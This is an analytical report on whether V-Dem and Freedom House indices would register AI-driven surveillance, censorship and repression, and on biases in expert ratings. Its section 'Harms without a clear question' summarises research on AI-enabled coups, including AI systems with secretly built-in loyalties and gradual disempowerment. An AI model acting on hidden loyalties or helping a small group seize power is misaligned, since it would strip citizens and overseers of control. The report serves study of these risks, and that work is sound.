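The 2026 edition devotes more space to laws that regulate AI than to governments' own use of it. In February 2026 India began to require prominent labels on AI-generated content. The same rules cut the time platforms have to remove anything the authorities flag from 36 hours to three. Vesteinsson notes that this leaves little time to examine a complaint and pushes platforms towards deletion. Civil society groups fear that the government will use the rules against independent journalism and satire. The Mexican arrests under San Luis Potosí's AI law raise a similar concern.

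Other laws described in the 2026 edition look less dangerous. Britain extended a law on non-consensual intimate images to cover people who make them with AI tools. Australia decided to apply its age limits for online services to some AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate friendship or romance.

By June 2026, policymakers in 10 of the 38 countries had proposed, passed or implemented age checks for social media or other non-pornographic content. Some platforms estimate users' ages from a face scan or their behaviour. A bill in Turkey would instead require users to verify their age through a government identity system, and Turkey routinely imprisons people for what they write online. Vesteinsson warns that the bill would effectively tie every social media account to a real name. It would also make AI monitoring more powerful, since the police would no longer have to work out who wrote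 a post.

Neither edition's main essay attributes a rise or fall in any country's score mainly to its government's use of AI. The large declines came from shutdowns, arrests and censorship in countries such as Kenya, Venezuela and Iran. Bangladesh improved the most in both editions, after an uprising removed its prime minister. AI may have helped some governments decide whom to arrest or what to block, but the essays do not separate its effect from that of other repression.

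### Why the 2026 totals are not comparable with earlier ones

The 2026 edition covers about half as many countries as the one before. The countries it kept are mostly populous. Vesteinsson said at the launch event that they have about 71% of the world's internet users (transcribed in Hendrix, 2026, *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet*).

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
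|---|---|---|
| Countries assessed | 72 | 38 |
| Share of the world's internet users | 89% | 71% |
| Countries that declined | 27 (38%) | 16 (42%) |
| Countries that improved | 17 (24%) | 8 (21%) |
| Countries with no overall change | 28 (39%) | 14 (37%) |

Freedom House selected the 38 countries to cover a range of regions, types of government and forms of internet control, so they are not a random sample of the 72. The fall in the number of declining countries from 27 to 16, and the rise in their share from 38% to 42%, are therefore not sound evidence that conditions improved or worsened overall.

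A researcher needs to know how many of those same 38 countries declined in the 2025 edition to tell whether declines became more common among them in 2026. The totals show only that the number was between zero and 27. Declines became more common if it was 10, but less common if it was 20. The comparison requires the 38 countries' scores from the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions, because the changes reported in 2025 are measured from the 2024 scores.

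The smaller sample can make changes at the top of the ranking misleading. The highest score fell from 94 in 2025, when Iceland led, to 91 in 2026, when Estonia led with the same score it had the year before. Iceland almost certainly disappeared from the top because it was one of the paused countries. If Freedom House had still covered it, Iceland would have had to lose at least four points to fall behind Estonia, and a four-point loss would have matched Iran's decline.

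The share of the world's internet users who live in countries rated Free has the same problem. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports that it is only 9.1%. When Freedom House pauses its coverage of a Free country, people there no longer count towards that share, so it can fall without anyone losing any freedom.

Freedom House has not directly explained the pause, though a note in the 2026 edition describes how it selected the remaining countries and asks readers to donate. Lack of money is very probably the cause. The US State Department had funded the project through a multiyear grant, which it terminated on 4 March 2025 as part of a wider freeze on foreign aid. Freedom House continued the project with money from other donors, including the Dutch foreign ministry and Google. Tech Policy Press' *Global Internet Freedom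 Declines for 15th Consecutive Year* (2025) reports that the organisation had to lay off a large portion of its staff.

Freedom House says it changed its scoring process in 2025 because of budget constraints. In earlier editions, at least one outside researcher or organisation wrote a full report on each country and proposed its scores. These writers then met by region to criticise and adjust one another's drafts, and staff made a final review. For the 2025 edition, staff did the research and reviewed the scores themselves, and consulted independent experts about the scores for most countries. In 2026, according to Hendrix and Jahangir, Freedom House relied on staff-written summaries and consulted independent experts on only some countries.

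This makes the rating less useful for detecting AI's effects. A local researcher may hear about a police force's new monitoring software before anything is published about it, while staff who work mainly from public sources could miss it. Shorter country summaries also give readers less to check a score against. A difference between the 2024 and 2025 scores could partly reflect a change in who did the scoring. This break falls in the middle of the data for researchers comparing the years before and after generative AI became widespread.

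## Would AI-driven surveillance, censorship and repression change the experts' answers?

AI can change a score only if it affects something a question covers. V-Dem's most relevant questions are in the Digital Society Survey, which covers the years since 2000. The *Digital Society Survey Codebook* (Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues, 2026) lists 37 questions, none of which mentions AI, face recognition or cameras. Some definitions are old, and the examples of social media still include Google+, which closed in 2019.

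V-Dem's questions don't mention AI. They cover what governments do, whatever tools they use, which lets researchers compare a year when police officers read people's posts with a year when software did. But an expert who lowers a score because of AI leaves no record of the reason.

### The questions one by one

The table covers five questions from the Digital Society Survey and three from Freedom House.

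| Question | What AI would have to change | What could change without moving the answer |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem: how comprehensive is government monitoring of political content on social media? | The government monitors more content or more political issues | Better analysis of content it already monitors |
| V-Dem: how much political content on social media does the government censor? | It removes a much larger share of political posts | Faster removal of the same posts |
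| V-Dem: how often does the government block websites for political reasons? | It blocks more political sites | Chatbots that avoid a political topic |
| V-Dem: how likely is arrest for a post that opposes the government? | Each critic who posts runs a higher risk of arrest | Punishments other than arrest |
| V-Dem: how often does the government use social media to mislead its own population? | It spreads falsehoods about more political issues | More posts, or more convincing ones, about the same issues |
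| Freedom in the World: can people express personal views without fear of surveillance or retribution? | More people are afraid to speak | Surveillance that nobody knows about |
| Freedom on the Net: does state surveillance of the internet infringe on privacy? | Online surveillance becomes more intrusive | Cameras in streets and stations |
| Freedom on the Net: does data collection by technology companies infringe on privacy? | Companies collect more, or pass more to the state | Surveillance that uses only the state's own data |

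V-Dem's definition of social media includes private messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp, so a government that reads every public post but no encrypted messages should not yet get the lowest score for monitoring. The definition covers platforms on which people share content with networks of other people, which excludes conversations with chatbots. A government could read all of those conversations without giving experts a clear reason to change their answers. Traditional phone calls are also excluded, so using software to recognise voices on the phone network wouldn't count as monitoring social media.

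The censorship scale oddly gives its lowest score to governments that block all social media platforms, and its next lowest to those that successfully censor all political content on them. Suppose a government has banned foreign platforms because it can't control them, then lets them back in once AI can filter them. Its score would rise. People would gain a way to keep in touch with relatives and run small businesses, but would be no freer to discuss politics.

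The next category up covers governments that censor "a significant portion" of political content. A country could stay in that category even if an AI filter raised the share from 40% to 90%, a change critics would notice immediately.

The DeepSeek model's silence about Tiananmen is hard to score under a question about website blocking, because the government has neither blocked a site nor deleted a post. The nearest alternative is V-Dem's question on whether the main online media outlets represent a wide range of political views, but a chatbot is not obviously a media outlet. Mechkova and colleagues also advise caution with that indicator because the statistical model did not produce stable estimates for it in the latest release. Freedom on the Net handles the case better because its checklist includes legal requirements for generative AI to restrict content, but it covers far fewer countries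 than V-Dem.

The experts' answers on government disinformation depend on how many political issues it covers. If a government spreads falsehoods about half of the key issues in 1,000 posts a month, and AI raises that to 100,000 posts on the same issues, the correct answer stays the same. This is a serious limitation because generative AI's most obvious effect on propaganda is to increase its volume.

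AI's effects might show up sooner in V-Dem's questions about capacity. Experts rate whether the government has enough staff and resources to regulate online content under existing law, and AI reduces the number of staff it needs. But a high capacity score doesn't mean a country is less free, since a democracy may also be good at enforcing its laws against fraud. V-Dem has similar questions about the capacity to block websites and shut down the internet, but none about the capacity to monitor people.

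### The questions that count towards the democracy indices

None of these five V-Dem questions can lower the Liberal Democracy Index, because the index uses nothing from the Digital Society Survey. In version 16 of the dataset, released in March 2026, V-Dem uses only one of the survey's questions in any index. That question, about disinformation by political parties, goes into a separate Electoral Integrity Index. None of the Liberal Democracy Index's indicators is specifically about AI or surveillance.

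Of the broader indicators, AI is most likely to affect the index through freedom of discussion, media self-censorship, repression of civil society organisations and freedom of movement within the country. Version 16 of the index still includes all four.

For freedom of discussion, *V-Dem Codebook v15* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2025) tells experts to consider whether people can talk about politics at home and in public without fear of harassment. Fear of cameras or phone monitoring would seem to count. But four of the five answer categories describe how often or how harshly anyone intervenes when people speak, and there is little to intervene in if everyone has learned to keep quiet. An expert who goes by the definition would give such a country a low score, while one who goes by the answer categories might give it a fairly high one.

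V-Dem's experts rate repression of civil society organisations by the kind of punishment the government uses. A government that uses fines, dismissals from jobs or denial of social services gets 3 out of 4, which V-Dem labels weak repression. Short detentions lower the score to 2, and imprisoning the leaders of lawful opposition groups lowers it to 1. An AI system that identified activists and automatically cut off their benefits would therefore fit category 3. If it replaced imprisonment, the score could rise from 1 to 3. Some of that rise would be deserved, since losing a benefit is better than going to prison. But the system might punish a hundred times as many people, and the answer categories don't measure how many people are punished.

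The face recognition arrests in the Moscow Metro mainly affect freedom of assembly. V-Dem has a question on peaceful assembly, but uses it only in the Electoral Integrity Index. The arrests could lower Russia's score on the Liberal Democracy Index only indirectly, for example if experts also treated them as repression of civil society organisations.

Outside social media, V-Dem asks about surveillance in one indicator, campus integrity. This indicator covers politically motivated surveillance at universities, which would include cameras in lecture halls. It contributes to V-Dem's Academic Freedom Index but not to its Liberal Democracy Index.

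### When the scale runs out

The lowest category for social media monitoring already means that the government surveils virtually all content. Once every expert on a country has chosen it, further deterioration can't lower the country's score.

Much of what AI adds to surveillance comes after that point. Suppose people in a country write 50 million posts a day and the police store all of them. Their 1,000 officers can each read 2,000 posts a day, so together they read 2 million, or 4%. The police then install a language model that reads all 50 million and sends the officers the 2 million most critical. The police store no more posts than before and the officers read no more, but they are now far more likely to notice a critic.

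V-Dem doesn't define surveillance, so whether the score changes depends on what each expert means by it. An expert who counts storing posts as surveillance would have chosen the lowest category before the AI model arrived and could not go lower afterwards. An expert who counts only posts that somebody reads might have chosen "limited" before, and would drop three categories once software reads everything. Both answers are reasonable, and the measurement model corrects for differences in how strict experts are but not for differences in what they mean by surveillance.

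The disinformation scale also has no category worse than a government that spreads falsehoods about all key political issues. For arrests, the lowest category is "extremely likely". If critics already face a 95% risk of arrest, a system that identifies those who would have escaped removes the last chance of speaking anonymously but barely changes the answer.

Scores that are already too low to fall further are mainly a problem for research on the harshest governments. In most countries, including Britain, the police don't monitor everything, so the monitoring score still has room to fall. But the score covers only social media, so British police forces' use of face recognition vans can't affect it.

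An analyst who suspects that a country has reached the bottom of a scale can check the experts' individual answers. If three of five experts chose the lowest category and two chose the next one up, the estimate can still fall. If all five chose the lowest, an unchanged estimate in later years is not evidence that conditions stopped getting worse.

### Arrests that never happen

Successful surveillance can also make a country look calmer. In *Preventing and Responding to Dissent* (2016), the political scientists Emily Ritter and Courtenay Conrad argue that governments use repression both to respond to protest and to prevent it. People who expect punishment often stay at home, and governments that expect protest act before it starts. Researchers observe only the protests and crackdowns that still happen after both sides have anticipated each other. Few arrests may therefore mean either that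 a government is tolerant or that it has frightened people so much that it rarely needs to arrest anyone.

Suppose 1,000 people in a country are inclined to criticise the government online, 100 of them harshly and 900 mildly. The police then acquire AI that can identify who wrote anonymous posts.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh critics who post | 100 | 5 |
| Their risk of arrest | 20% | 80% |
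| Mild critics who post | 900 | 600 |
| Their risk of arrest | 1% | 2% |
| Total arrests | 29 | 16 |
| Arrests per 100 critics who post | 2.9 | 2.6 |

Arrests fall by almost half, though the risk has quadrupled for harsh critics and doubled for mild ones. A researcher who counted arrests would conclude that repression had eased. Dividing arrests by the number of people who still post doesn't solve the problem. That rate falls too, because most of those who would have run the highest risk have stopped posting. If all 1,000 had carried on as before, the police would have arrested 98 of them.

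V-Dem's question is a better measure here than a count of arrests, because experts rate how likely a citizen is to be arrested if they post something against the government. In this example, the correct answer is that the likelihood has risen. But the experts can observe only 16 arrests among 605 people. To answer correctly, they also have to know that 395 others have stopped posting criticism and why they stopped.

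Some experts will notice the effect. An expert who lives in the country may have friends who deleted their accounts or editors who stopped commissioning certain articles. It is harder to notice from abroad, and harder still if it builds up over several years.

Freedom House's question on personal expression avoids part of the problem because it explicitly covers fear of surveillance. In the example, the 395 silent critics are evidence for a lower score even if the police arrest nobody. But the question is worth only 4 of the 100 points in Freedom in the World, and reviewers still have to find out about people who have left no public trace.

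For another Digital Society question, experts rate how often ordinary people use social media to organise political action offline, from almost never to regularly. If surveillance deters people, this kind of organising should become rarer. An analyst who sees monitoring increase, organising decline and arrests stay flat has some reason to suspect deterrence. Organising might also decline because people are more content, but then monitoring wouldn't have to increase. The pattern isn't proof of deterrence, because activists may have moved to private groups that experts can't see.

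### Secret and narrowly targeted measures

V-Dem tells its experts to include the work of unofficial agents, even if it is not officially recorded, but experts can include only what they hear about. Older forms of mass surveillance needed large numbers of informers, clerks and analysts, any of whom might talk. If AI does most of the listening and sorting, fewer people need to know that a programme exists, and experts are less likely to find out.

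A government that wants its surveillance to deter protest has to let people know that it is watching, and the experts will probably learn of it too. The indices are therefore most likely to miss measures intended to catch or outmanoeuvre people, such as software that maps an opposition party's private contacts. The harm might not affect the scores until the party lost its organisers or failed at an election, and by then few experts would connect it with AI.

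Experts may be fully aware of repression that targets few people and still have no reason to lower a national score by much. Suppose AI helps a government identify the 200 people who organise most of the protests in a country of 40 million, and police detain them all, which is one person in 200,000. On the question about freedom of discussion, an expert could fairly call these isolated cases, which is the second-highest answer. But the detentions may put an end to large protests. V-Dem's question on civil society is more sensitive to this kind of repression, because imprisoning leaders who have acted lawfully is enough for the second-lowest answer.

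Xinjiang shows the same problem on a much larger scale. V-Dem's questions on freedom of movement cover travel between regions and use of public streets, and experts are supposed to consider restrictions on particular social groups, so checkpoints and AI-driven risk scores are clearly relevant. But the answers depend on the share of the population affected, and a country where only a small minority lacks full freedom of movement gets 3 out of 4. Uyghurs make up less than 1% of China's population, so restrictions that applied only to them would lower the freedom-of-movement answer by one category, however severe they were.

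V-Dem has a better question for such cases. Experts rate whether all social groups, including ethnic and religious ones, enjoy the same civil liberties, and they choose the lowest answer if some groups have far fewer than the general population. They also estimate what percentage of people live in areas where officials' respect for civil liberties is significantly weaker than the national average. V-Dem uses both measures in its index of egalitarian democracy but not in its Liberal Democracy Index, so a researcher who studies only the main indices could miss the best-documented case of AI-assisted repression.

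### Visible projects that work badly

Experts may also make the opposite error and lower a score because of a system that barely works. Governments like to announce AI projects, companies exaggerate what the systems can do, and journalists write about them.

Foreign news reports often described China's social credit system as a single score that AI calculates for every citizen. No such national score exists, and much of the system consists of blacklists of people and companies that have broken rules or ignored court orders. An expert who relied on those reports would have overestimated how closely the government could track individuals.

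Questions about capacity are probably the most vulnerable to this mistake, because an expert who has never seen a system in operation has to rely mostly on official claims and press coverage. Monitoring is almost as hard to judge. A false impression should affect the arrests question less, since experts can ask whether anyone has been arrested.

Surveillance that works badly can still reduce freedom of discussion, at least until people discover how bad it is. A camera network that can't recognise faces may silence people who believe that it can. A lower score for discussion would then be correct, even if the expert who gave it wrongly thought that the network was identifying everyone.

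The size of the error depends on how many experts make it. In the earlier example of five invented experts, the estimate would fall from 0.61 to 0.15 if two of the reliable experts each moved down one category because of an exaggerated news story. The uncertainty ranges for the two years would still overlap, so a careful analyst of that one country wouldn't treat the fall as established. But a study of 50 countries averages many small changes. If experts in every country had read the same kind of story, their errors would point in the same direction and wouldn't cancel out.

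A researcher can check whether a fall in the monitoring score is followed by changes in self-censorship, discussion, organising or arrests. If the score falls after a government announces a new system, but experts report no such changes over the next few years, the system may have been mostly for show, its effects may have been secret, or it may have been aimed at very few people. Scores alone can't show which explanation is right, so the researcher would also need evidence on whether the system was in use and how well it worked.

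### Harms without a clear question

Researchers expect more advanced AI to cause some political harms that don't involve censorship or surveillance. The indices cover these harms poorly or not at all.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could let a small group seize power because the group would need fewer people to cooperate. Coups and dictatorships have always depended on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, resign or talk to the press. A leader who could replace them with AI systems would no longer have to persuade them. The paper warns about systems openly loyal to one leader, systems with loyalties that somebody has secretly built in, and a small group's exclusive access to the most capable AI.

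V-Dem would almost certainly register a successful coup. Its Liberal Democracy Index falls sharply when someone concentrates power openly. V-Dem reports that the United States' score fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, mainly because of lower ratings for checks on the executive, the rule of law, and freedom of expression and the media. Only 36 of the 25,464 yearly country scores since 1789 were down more from the year before. The largest drop, 0.49, was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year of the German invasion.

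V-Dem has no question on whether a country's military AI would obey an unlawful order, or on who controls its instructions. A country could therefore keep a high score during preparations for an AI-enabled coup, until somebody used that AI to take power.

Replacing officials with AI could even raise some scores. The Liberal Democracy Index includes an indicator of rigorous and impartial public administration. If a government used software to process permits, clerks could no longer take bribes or favour relatives when issuing them, so experts might reasonably give a better answer. The same change would remove clerks who might have refused to draw up a list of opposition members, but the indicator would not capture that loss.

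V-Dem's questions about the civil service don't fill the gap. Coppedge and colleagues list one on how many state administrators receive a regular salary and another on whether appointments depend on merit or connections. If a ministry replaced 90% of its staff with AI and kept a few well-qualified, salaried managers, it could still get the highest rating on both. V-Dem's matching questions for the armed forces have the same weakness.

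Power held by AI companies is also hard to find in the scores. V-Dem asks experts to rate whether a state is free from the control of other states in its domestic policy, but tells them to leave out restrictions from market forces and "trans-national corporations". A government would therefore still count as autonomous if it depended on one foreign company for the AI that runs its police, tax office and hospitals, and had to change its policies when the company objected. V-Dem also asks which groups a government relies on for support. An AI company could count as part of the business elite, but the answer would not distinguish it from a bank or a mining company. Freedom on the Net asks about companies' use of personal data, which affects privacy but is only a small part of the power AI companies might have.

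*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a slower process in which nobody has to seize power. They argue that states have served their citizens partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of that work, governments would have less reason to respond to people, and people would have less power to make them. Elections could continue, newspapers could publish freely and courts could stay independent, while having less and less influence on what the state did. In that case, every component of the Liberal Democracy Index could stay close to its maximum.

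No country is in this position today, so the missing questions don't make current scores wrong. The indices might also detect the process later, because a government that no longer needed its citizens might well start to restrict their rights, and experts would notice that. But by then people would have lost much of their ability to resist.

One V-Dem question comes close to measuring this kind of dependence. Experts choose the government's main source of revenue from categories that distinguish states funded by assets they control directly, such as oil, from states that have to tax their people. Political scientists have long argued that oil wealth makes rulers less accountable, and revenue from AI might have a similar effect. However, the top category combines taxes on income with taxes on corporate profits and capital. A government could switch from relying on taxes on wages to relying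 on taxes on the profits of a few AI companies, and the experts' answer would stay the same.

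## Are the experts' ratings biased?

Experts can distort a score by differing in how strict they are, by favouring some governments, or by all becoming stricter or more lenient at the same time. V-Dem's measurement model corrects for much of the ordinary disagreement between experts, but it can't detect a change in standards that they all share. This is a serious problem for research on AI, because experts in different countries read much of the same news about AI, so their standards could shift together.

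### Disagreement, favouritism and shifting standards

V-Dem's experts often disagree. Little and Meng calculate in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that experts answering the same question typically differ from their average rating by 20% to 25% of the scale, or almost one point on a scale from 0 to 4. V-Dem's model is built to handle such differences.

Favouritism is harder to correct. The answers of an expert who favours the government stand out only if the country's other experts don't share that bias. Anchoring vignettes, in which experts rate imaginary countries, don't help much, because an expert who is lenient only towards one real government will rate the imaginary countries like everybody else.

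A change in standards that all experts share is the hardest to detect. The model assumes that each expert's thresholds stay the same over time. Suppose that in one year every expert raises every threshold by an amount d. The probability that an expert chooses category k or a lower one used to be F((τₖ − z)/σ). It becomes

F((τₖ + d − z)/σ) = F((τₖ − (z − d))/σ)

The right-hand side is the probability for experts who kept their old standards while the true level in the country fell by d. The answers look the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from them alone which one happened. The model attributes the change to the country, even if nothing there has changed.

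Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, several of whom lead V-Dem, accept in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that the model would probably miss such a shift. They think a shift is unlikely, because experts answer narrow questions with a description of each answer category and know their country well enough to see when it is an exception to a global trend. But they report that V-Dem's historical experts, who mostly rate the years from 1789 to 1920, tend to be somewhat less strict than its experts on recent years. Experts' standards therefore do depend on what they have in mind when they answer.

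Human rights researchers ran into this problem earlier. In 2014 the political scientist Christopher Fariss argued that campaigners had become better at finding abuses. As Little and Meng summarise the argument, coders who relied on the campaigners' reports learned of more violations and in effect scored more harshly. Suppose a government tortures 100 prisoners every year, and campaigners document 20 cases in 1985 and 60 in 2010. A coder who relies on the reports will conclude that torture has tripled, even though the number of victims has not changed.

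Fariss built a model that allowed standards to change, and concluded that respect for human rights had improved. Such a model needs some measures whose standards have stayed fixed, and Fariss used records of large-scale killings. David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov later argued that the improvement depended on those records. AI could cause a new version of the problem if researchers use it to search procurement notices or leaked files, because they may find many more surveillance contracts even when governments signed no more than before.

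### The case for growing pessimism

Little and Meng suspect that the recent worldwide decline in expert ratings comes at least partly from a shared shift in how experts rate countries. So they looked at facts that any qualified person with the right information should agree on, mostly for the years since 1980.

| Indicator | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ruling parties losing elections | No clear trend since about 2000 |
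| Winners' share of votes and seats | Fell, so winners became less dominant |
| Index of multiparty competition (0 to 1) | Rose from about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s, then stayed level |
| Leaders evading term limits, 2000 to 2018 | 60 attempts in 234 cases, 34 of them successful, with no clear trend |
| Constitutional limits on the executive | About as common as before, or slightly more so |
| Journalists in jail | Rising since about 2000 |
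| Journalists murdered | Falling since about 2008 |

They also averaged twelve indicators into a single index, leaving out the two on journalists. In 2020 the index was almost as high as it had ever been. If countries are weighted by population, the index declines from about 2018, but that result depends heavily on India and China.

Little and Meng treat the change in an average score as the real change plus any change in the bias that experts share. That bias could grow because the internet makes abuses more visible, because standards rise, or because experts start to see their own country as part of a global trend. Reported backsliding events per affected country more than doubled between 2000 and 2018. Little and Meng call this evidence suggestive, since more backsliding would also lead to more reports.

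Leaders may also have switched to subtler methods that only an expert would notice. Little and Meng reply that if those methods worked, ruling parties should be winning more elections. This reply is reasonable for vote-rigging but weak for AI surveillance, because a party that already wins every election can't win more of them, and police who use face recognition to prevent a protest may not gain the government any votes.

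### What elections and jailed journalists leave out

Gorokhovskaia, Freedom House's research director for strategy and design, replied in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* (2024) that Freedom House's scores for the electoral process barely changed after 2005, and improved slightly for a time, while its scores for expression, association and the rule of law fell considerably. Freedom House therefore largely agrees with Little and Meng about elections. They differ over civil liberties, where most of AI's effects would fall.

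Gorokhovskaia also shows that counts can mislead. Russia had 31 murders of journalists before 2010 and six afterwards, yet independent Russian media now exist only outside the country. In Nicaragua, two journalists had been murdered since 1993 and two were in prison. Those counts leave out the closure of 20 independent news outlets in 2021 and the seizure of newspapers' ink and paper.

To guard against impressions, Freedom House changes a score only if an event set off the change or a gradual development reached its conclusion, the change is real and not just proposed or intended, and there is evidence of its effect. These conditions should stop an analyst from lowering a score just because a government has announced an AI project. They may also delay the response to AI surveillance that grows a little every year and whose effects are hard to document. Gorokhovskaia adds that 72% of the analysts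 were outside the United States in 2022, though analysts living abroad are still exposed to international news.

Knutsen and colleagues criticise Little and Meng's index itself. It gives China a perfect score from 1982 to 2017, including 1989, the year of the Tiananmen massacre. The index has data for China on only four of its indicators, all easy to satisfy, and China's 1982 constitution introduced term limits. Turkey gets its highest score for 1980, the year of a military coup.

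They also dispute that facts and judgements are so different. In a leading dataset on elections, two coders working on the same case agreed 83% of the time on average, but only 58% of the time on the hardest question. In *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, the philosopher of science Crasnow (2025) likewise argues that Little and Meng's idea of objectivity is a poor fit for a concept like democracy.

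In their rejoinder, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng repeat that they never meant the index to rate individual countries. They also point out that none of their critics disputes the main finding that electoral competition has not declined. Both points are fair, but the criticisms show that stable election results are not evidence of stable freedom of speech, so those results can't settle whether experts' ratings of free speech have become too pessimistic.

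### Looking for pessimism among the experts

Knutsen and colleagues checked V-Dem's data for signs of growing pessimism among experts. If experts everywhere had become more pessimistic, scores should have fallen in most countries and on most questions. Between 2012 and 2022, the Electoral Democracy Index clearly fell in 32 countries, clearly rose in 11, and showed no clear change in more than 100. Indicators of expression, censorship and the repression of civil society were among those that declined most often, and indicators of elections declined least often. This is good evidence against general pessimism, but weaker evidence against alarm about particular subjects. News about AI would probably cause more alarm about censorship and surveillance than about vote-buying.

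V-Dem lets experts revise their old answers, so those whose standards had risen might have lowered their ratings of earlier years. Knutsen and colleagues compared the 2019 and 2023 releases and found that fewer than 1.4% of experts had changed their answers for any variable in the electoral index, and that the changes were not consistently more pessimistic. However, this test would miss experts who apply a stricter standard only to new years.

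They also checked whether scores in different countries had begun to move together, and found that one-year changes have, if anything, become less alike. A large, sudden shift in all the experts' standards would probably have shown up in this test, but a slow one might not. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average electoral score across 167 countries fell from 0.531 in 2012 to 0.494 in 2022, or less than 0.004 a year. If a shared drift in standards lowered scores by that much each year, it would be hard to see among the much larger changes in individual countries, but over ten years it would account for the whole decline.

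Pessimists might also be more willing to become coders. Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues tested this in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (2024), using surveys of political scientists at American universities. In 2023 they asked 544 political scientists about V-Dem and had them rate several countries. Average ratings were higher among those V-Dem had invited to code than among the rest for 12 of 13 countries, and higher among those willing to code than among the unwilling for all 13.

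Twitter use made little difference either. In October 2022, political scientists who didn't use Twitter rated American democracy 65 out of 100. Those who used it without posting regularly about democracy gave 68, and those who posted about it at least weekly gave 66. These results make it unlikely that V-Dem attracts unusually pessimistic people. But Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge that political scientists as a group may have become too pessimistic, which comparing them with one another wouldn't detect.

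V-Dem has also published working papers on the problem. Tetteh and Edgell (2024) analyse how plausible it is that experts' errors change over time. *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 334 of V-Dem's experts, about 20% of those eligible, answered a few extra questions in 2024. Among these experts, 88% thought that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. Those who were gloomy about the world also tended to be gloomy about their own country, but either view could have influenced the other, since an expert on a declining country may generalise from it.

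Marquardt and colleagues tested whether experts' views of the world affect their views of their own country by randomizing the order of the questions. About half of the experts had to think about the global trend before they judged their own country's. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial increase), these experts gave their country 0.31 on average, while the others gave 0.35. The difference is in the direction Little and Meng would expect, but it could easily be due to chance, as its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.11 to 0.02.

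Oddly, the same change of order made experts more negative about their country's restaurants by 0.08, a statistically significant difference. Marquardt and colleagues take this as a sign that experts can keep a general mood separate from their judgments of the subject they know. However, the confidence intervals for restaurants and democracy overlap a lot, so the experiment doesn't show that the effect on restaurants was really larger. The intervention was also mild, because people who had followed years of news about democratic decline had little need for a survey question to remind them of it.

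Marquardt and colleagues then compared the experts' views with how their V-Dem ratings had changed between 2012 and 2023. For the indicators in the Liberal Democracy Index, experts with the most optimistic view of their own country had rating changes 0.16 higher, on a scale from −1 to 1, than those with the most pessimistic view. For views of the world, the difference was 0.09. They conclude that pessimism about the world plays a minor role at most.

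But the average decline in the experts' ratings is also small, at 0.03. Their average view of the global trend was 0.18, where 0.5 means no change. If it had been 0.5, the correlation implies that their ratings would have changed by about 0.03 more in the positive direction (0.32 × 0.09), roughly the size of the average decline. The correlation can't show that pessimism caused the decline, and the experiment found no clear sign that it did. Still, a bias that is negligible for one country could greatly affect a world average.

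### Predicting the scores from observable facts

Weitzel and colleagues tested for bias using 26 observable facts, such as vote shares, changes of government and whether several parties could compete. For each index, they trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, to predict scores from these facts. They trained it on data from before 2000, when few people were worried about backsliding, and then used it to predict the scores for later years.

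| Average score (0 to 1) | 2005 | 2012 | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index | 0.518 | 0.531 | 0.521 | 0.494 |
| Predicted from facts | 0.518 | 0.533 | 0.553 | 0.542 |
| Freedom House | 0.586 | 0.565 | 0.555 | 0.526 |
| Predicted from facts | 0.607 | 0.633 | 0.652 | 0.641 |

The gap for V-Dem appears late and reaches 0.048 in 2022. The gap for Freedom House is 0.115. Weitzel and colleagues suspect that Freedom House's method changed around its 2006 edition, when it reworded questions and went from 14 analysts to 23. They think its ratings are probably unreliable for measuring change over time. This is a smaller problem for research on AI, since most of the relevant systems came into use well after 2006, but it is a reason not to compare recent scores with those from the 1990s.

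A gap doesn't prove that the experts are wrong. V-Dem's scores fell below the predictions in Hungary, Turkey and India, among other countries, and Little and Meng themselves believe that Hungary has backslid. Experts there may have noticed losses that the 26 facts don't cover. Weitzel and colleagues reply that serious restrictions on the media should eventually help the ruling party in elections, and so show up in the facts. With AI surveillance, that could take many years, or never happen if the government would have won anyway.

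These doubts matter little for large declines in single countries. The United States' liberal democracy score, for example, recently fell by 0.18 in one year, far more than any shared drift in the ratings that the tests could have missed. The world average is much less reliable. If AI reduced freedom slightly in many countries, the effect would be a few hundredths of a point, and the tests could have missed a change in the experts' standards of about that size.

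### Do the ratings favour friendly governments?

Because Freedom House is American and has received US government money, critics have long suspected it of favouring American allies. In 2016 the political scientist Nils Steiner compared its scores with those of other indices and found evidence of this bias, mainly in the earlier decades. Such a comparison shows that two indices rate allies differently, but not which of them is right.

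Freedom House has also greatly changed how it produces its ratings. For many years one person, Raymond Gastil, did all the coding. Weitzel and colleagues find that Freedom House's scores departed sharply from the scores they predicted in the early 1990s, around the time Gastil left. Freedom House now typically has 150 to 170 analysts and advisers. Evidence of bias under Gastil is therefore a poor guide to whether the scores are biased for the years in which governments adopted AI.

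V-Dem's experts depend less on one country's outlook, but they have political views too. Knutsen and colleagues cite a study of V-Dem's corruption questions, which found that supporters of free markets did not rate free-market economies as less corrupt, and that strong believers in liberal democracy did not favour liberal countries. This is reassuring, but the study looked at ratings of corruption, not surveillance.

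Even a modest bias could mislead a study of AI exports. Suppose raters are slightly too harsh on governments that are close to China, and those governments also buy more Chinese surveillance equipment. The buyers will have lower scores than other countries even if the equipment has no effect. Looking at changes within each country removes a bias that stays constant, but not one that grows because raters become harsher on a government as it moves closer to China and buys the equipment in the same few years.

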